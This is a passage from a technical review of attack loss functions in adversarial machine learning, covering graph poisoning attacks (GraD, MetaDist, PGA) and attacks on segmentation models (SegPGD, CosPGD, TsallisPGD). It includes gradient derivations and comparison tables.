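∂CE/∂z_y = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

∂(−p)/∂z_y = −p(1 − p)

In CE, the factor 1/p cancels the factor p that would otherwise make the weight fade for confident errors. Without the logarithm, the weight peaks at p = 0.5, which is the decision boundary in a two-class problem. For the five example nodes, the weights are:

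| Node | Logit margin m | True-class probability p | CE weight | GraD weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| E | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With two classes, −ψ equals 1 − 2p, so GraD's loss ranks edges exactly as the probability margin does. Liu and colleagues thus arrived at nearly the same loss as PyTorch Geometric's default for PR-BCD. With more classes, the two losses differ because the boundary can lie well below p = 0.5. A node whose probability is split evenly between five classes is on the boundary but has a GraD weight of 0.16, while a securely classified node with p = 0.6 has a weight of 0.24.

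Liu and colleagues also measured the gradients that individual nodes produced on Cora and Citeseer, and found that with GraD, nodes classified with medium confidence produced the largest gradients. They attribute this to where such nodes lie in the model's hidden space, but the factor p(1 − p) is a simpler explanation.

GraD uses the same kind of surrogate model as Meta-Self and the same rule for flipping edges, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the loss. Three groups of researchers have made this comparison with a budget of 5% of the edges. Besides Liu and colleagues and Peng and Xu, they include Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. The table shows how many points lower a GCN's accuracy was after GraD than after Meta-Self:

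| Graph | Liu and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Peng and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| Cora ML | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Citeseer | 4.6 | −0.5 | 7.9 |
| Polblogs | 6.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

GraD was stronger in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but its advantage almost disappeared in the tests by Yoon and colleagues. They used only the largest connected component of each graph, and their results for GraD varied a lot (a standard deviation of 2.4 points on Cora over five runs), but neither fact clearly explains the difference.

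Yoon and colleagues also found a limit to what the attack loss can change. On Citeseer, where 10% of the nodes were training nodes, almost all of the roughly 180 edges flipped by MetaAttack touched at least one training node. The same was true of GraD. PGD, which doesn't differentiate through training, made about two thirds of its changes between unlabelled nodes. The second term of the meta-gradient causes this difference, because the surrogate model learns only from training nodes and edges near them have the most influence on its weights. When they removed that term, the changes spread out but the attack became much weaker. Adding unlabelled nodes to the surrogate model's training loss worked better, lowering accuracy on Cora to about 75.3%, compared with 76.9% for MetaAttack.

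### MetaDist: aiming for confident errors

Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, replaces each pseudo-label with a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. The soft labels come from a "teacher", a surrogate model trained on the clean graph. A "student" model then trains on the changed graph, and the attacker tries to make the student's predictions differ as much as possible from the teacher's.

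The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures such differences. If t_c and q_c are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class c, its two versions are

ordinary KL = Σ_c t_c log(t_c / q_c)

reverse KL = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / t_c)

The derivative of ordinary KL with respect to the student's logit for class c is q_c − t_c. If the teacher is confident, this is almost the same as the CE derivative, so ordinary KL also favours confident errors. For reverse KL, the derivative is

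q_c · ( log(q_c / t_c) − reverse KL )

With two classes, this gives each node a weight of

q(1 − q) · (m_teacher − m_student)

where q is the student's probability for the class the teacher favours, and the margins are measured for that class. The first part is GraD's weight. The second part grows as the student moves away from the teacher, which shifts the peak past the decision boundary. The table shows the weights when the teacher gives its preferred class a probability of 0.95:

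| Student's probability q | CE | Ordinary KL | GraD | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Reverse KL peaks at about q = 0.36, where the student already disagrees with the teacher. At q = 0.10 it still has more than half of its peak weight, while GraD has about a third. An attacker using reverse KL therefore keeps pushing a node for longer after its prediction changes. This is consistent with Peng and Xu's results, in which most of the wrong predictions caused by GraD had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, while those caused by MetaDist were mostly close to 1.

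Pushing nodes this far would waste edges in an attack on a fixed model. In a poisoning attack, it may help for the same reason as in transferred attacks. The victim trains from scratch on the changed graph, so its decision boundary won't be exactly where the surrogate's was.

Peng and Xu's second reason for using reverse KL is that its gradients for uncertain nodes were more than ten times as large as GraD's. This is less convincing, because scaling all the scores equally doesn't change which edge a greedy attack chooses.

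MetaDist also updates the teacher during the attack. After each flip, the teacher takes one training step using the student's gradient and produces new soft labels for the changed graph. Peng and Xu argue that labels from the clean graph become less useful as the attack continues.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Peng and Xu compared these attacks on Cora with a budget of 5% of the edges. They trained the GCN on each changed graph ten times and averaged its accuracy:

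| Attack | Attack loss | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.75% |
| PGD-CE | CE | 83.71% |
| PGD-CW | Carlini-Wagner (CW) | 80.49% |
| Meta-Self | CE with pseudo-labels | 75.22% |
| GraD | −p with pseudo-labels | 69.50% |
| MetaDist with ordinary KL | ordinary KL | 74.95% |
| MetaDist with a fixed teacher | reverse KL | 68.37% |
| MetaDist | reverse KL | 67.23% |

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of MetaDist that differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL lowered accuracy by 7.7 points more than ordinary KL on Cora, and by 4.8 to 9.8 points more on the other three graphs. With ordinary KL, MetaDist was hardly stronger than Meta-Self on Cora, despite its soft labels and adaptive teacher. Those additions seem to achieve little while the loss still rewards confident errors.

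PGD-CE and PGD-CW also differ only in their loss. CE left the model slightly more accurate than it was without an attack, and CW was stronger on all four graphs. Geisler and colleagues found the reverse for evasion, where PGD did more damage with CE than with CW. The difference may be because Peng and Xu used the official code for each attack. If that code follows Xu and colleagues' formula, it computes the CW loss from probabilities, which gives more weight to nodes near the boundary than the logit version does.

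The 2.3-point gap between GraD and MetaDist is harder to interpret, because the two attacks differ in their loss, labels and teacher. With a fixed teacher, MetaDist was 1.1 points stronger than GraD on Cora but 1.0 point weaker on Citeseer. Nobody has run MetaDist with GraD's loss, so it isn't clear that confident errors are a better target than errors near the boundary. The comparison between PGD and the meta-gradient attacks is even weaker evidence about the loss, since PGD ignores how an edge affects training.

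### Nodes with several labels

Margin losses assume that each node has exactly one correct class, whose score the attacker can compare with the highest score among the other classes. This assumption fails when a node can have several labels. For instance, an account in a payment network may be part of a circular chain of transfers and also receive money from unusually many senders. In this multi-label setting, the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, with a decision boundary at a logit of zero.

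*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* introduced a loss for this case. For node i and label c, let y be 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is

L = average over all nodes and labels of σ( (2y_ic − 1) · z_ic )

where σ is the sigmoid function. The factor 2y − 1 is 1 or −1, so the signed logit is positive whenever the model is right. A logit of 2 gives 0.88 if the label applies and 0.12 if it doesn't. Since the loss is high for correct predictions, the attacker lowers it.

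If the model uses a sigmoid to turn each logit into a probability, this loss is the average probability of the right answer, so it is GraD's loss applied to each label separately. The weight of each decision is again p(1 − p), which always peaks on the boundary because each decision has only two outcomes.

The loss was tested on artificial payment networks with 8,192 accounts, about 49,000 transactions and 11 labels per account. An attacker who redirected 10% of the transactions to other accounts lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to about 80%. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the model ranks accounts that have a label above those that don't.

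The experiments didn't include another loss, so they can't show how much this one contributed. Because it focuses on the boundary, it is better suited to lowering accuracy than to lowering PR-AUC. A change that moves a logit from 0.1 to −0.1 creates a classification error, but it lowers PR-AUC only if it changes the account's rank relative to others. For a second task, labelling each transaction as legal or illicit, the attack used the tanh margin.

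### Choosing the target nodes before the attack

An attacker can also decide which nodes to attack before computing any loss. The partial graph attack (PGA) from *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* does this for evasion with three filters:

1. Remove the nodes that the model probably misclassifies. The attacker doesn't know the true labels, so this filter removes the nodes whose two highest logits are closest together.
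2. Of the remaining nodes, keep those with few neighbours.
3. Keep only those that also have a fairly small margin.

The first filter removes some of the most fragile correctly classified nodes along with the misclassified ones, but the attack was weaker without it. The second filter accounts for a node's number of neighbours, which losses based only on the margin do not.

On Cora, the filters selected 276 nodes. In separate attacks, 229 of them needed only one new neighbour to change class and the other 47 needed two. A 5% budget on this graph is about 264 edges, so PGA can use nearly all of it on nodes that need only one or two new edges. It then runs a greedy attack whose loss is the sum of the tanh margin and masked cross-entropy (MCE).

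The table shows a GCN's accuracy after the attack with different ways of choosing targets, at a 5% budget:

| Target nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Cora ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.0% | 63.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |
| Margin filter only | 67.6% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Degree filter only | 68.3% | 61.6% | 63.8% | 30.7% |
| Without the first filter | 68.8% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 31.0% |
| All three filters | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 30.0% |

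Every row uses the same loss, so the differences come from the choice of targets. Choosing targets by their number of neighbours worked at least as well as choosing them by margin on three of the four graphs. But random selection is a weak baseline, because the loss cannot direct the attack to fragile nodes outside the random set.

GR-BCD is a better comparison because the loss determines the choice. It lowered accuracy to 68.9% on Cora, 62.9% on Citeseer, 67.2% on Cora ML and 29.6% on PubMed. PGA lowered accuracy by a further 1.7 to 4.6 points on the first three graphs, but left it 0.4 points higher on PubMed. Some of PGA's gain may come from its other changes, such as considering only a small set of promising new neighbours.

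### One image, many pixels

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel of an image. An attacker who wants to lower its accuracy has to change more than 100,000 predictions with one altered image. Attacks usually limit the change to each colour value separately. A limit of 8/255, for example, allows each value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

There is no total budget to divide here, but the predictions still compete because each colour value affects the predictions for many pixels and can only go up or down. The direction of a signed gradient step depends on the weighted sum of the gradients from those predictions. If CE gives a large weight to pixels that are already wrong, they can determine the direction even when the opposite change would cause new errors.

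An early remedy was SegPGD (2022), which splits CE into one part for correctly classified pixels and another for misclassified ones. The attack starts with only the first part and gradually gives more weight to the second. The later CosPGD gives each pixel more weight the more confident the model is in the right class.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested MCE and a loss based on the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. The JS divergence compares the model's probabilities and the true label with the average of the two. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit has the size

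½ · p(1 − p) · log( (1 + p) / p )

This weight peaks at about p = 0.32 and falls to zero on both sides. Like reverse KL, the loss keeps pushing a prediction for a while after the prediction becomes wrong.

Croce and colleagues tested a robust model on the PASCAL VOC dataset with perturbations limited to 12/255. They reported accuracies of 56.6% after CosPGD, 45.3% after SegPGD, 38.6% with the JS loss and 31.5% with MCE. The comparison probably favoured the new JS and MCE losses, because the paper describes a stronger optimiser only for its own attacks, one that starts with twice the allowed limit and then tightens it.

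Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, ran all the losses with this optimiser for 300 steps. The table shows the accuracy of the same kind of robust model on PASCAL VOC, which was 92.7% before the attack, and each loss's average rank over 21 combinations of dataset, model and limit:

| Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 89.0% | 77.2% | 53.1% | 5.95 |
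| SegPGD | 88.7% | 73.0% | 35.9% | 4.05 |
| JS divergence | 88.7% | 74.0% | 38.4% | 3.71 |
| CosPGD | 88.8% | 73.1% | 34.6% | 2.81 |
| MCE | 89.2% | 73.8% | 31.5% | 2.43 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7% | 72.8% | 30.7% | 1.38 |

Giving less weight to misclassified pixels helped. MCE beat CE in 20 of the 21 settings, and the other four losses beat CE in all 21. The differences among the five were much smaller than their lead over CE at the largest limit. With the better optimiser, CosPGD improved by 22 points at 12/255 and overtook the JS loss, so most of its earlier deficit had little to do with its loss.

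MCE did well on image segmentation, even though it loses most of its advantage under PGD on graphs. Croce and colleagues warned that masked pixels could switch back and forth between right and wrong. On a graph, once the budget is full, the projection takes weight away from every edge change, so the changes that caused a node to be misclassified shrink after MCE masks that node. On an image, the projection only clips colour changes that exceed the limit. A misclassified pixel can therefore become correct again only if updates aimed at other pixels reverse the changes that caused the error, which probably explains why masking does less harm on images.

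### Moving the peak

TsallisPGD uses a family of losses with one adjustable parameter, q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes CE. At q = 0 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as GraD's loss. In general, a pixel's weight is p^(1−q) · (1 − p), which peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q). Lowering q therefore shifts the attack's weight towards pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

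Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of q. On the robust PASCAL VOC model, the accuracies were:

| q | Weight peaks at p = | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CE) | 0 | 89.0% | 77.4% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8% | 73.9% | 38.5% |
| 0 (as in GraD) | 0.50 | 88.9% | 73.1% | 34.2% |
| −1 | 0.67 | 89.3% | 73.9% | 31.5% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 89.7% | 75.1% | 31.6% |
| −3 | 0.80 | 90.0% | 76.4% | 32.3% |

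The best peak moves towards more confident pixels as the limit grows, from 0.33 to 0.50 to 0.67. The same three values were best on ADE20K, another dataset. This shift resembles the results on graphs, where losses that put weight on confident nodes caught up at large budgets. On a third dataset, Cityscapes, the pattern didn't hold, and negative values of q gave the lowest accuracy at all three limits.

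No single value of q was best everywhere, so TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. It starts by focusing on confident pixels and ends with plain CE. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images and used it unchanged in all 21 tests.

### When errors don't count equally

Researchers often judge segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU) instead of accuracy. For each class, they divide the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it by the number that belong to it or are assigned to it. They then average over the classes, so an error in a rare class matters more than one in a common class.

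Croce and colleagues couldn't attack mIoU directly because it depends on all the test images together. A class's score can't exceed the share of its pixels that the model gets right, so they divided each pixel's MCE by the number of pixels of its class in the training images. On the robust PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, this balanced version lowered mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for ordinary MCE, but it lowered accuracy only to 36.9%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary MCE.
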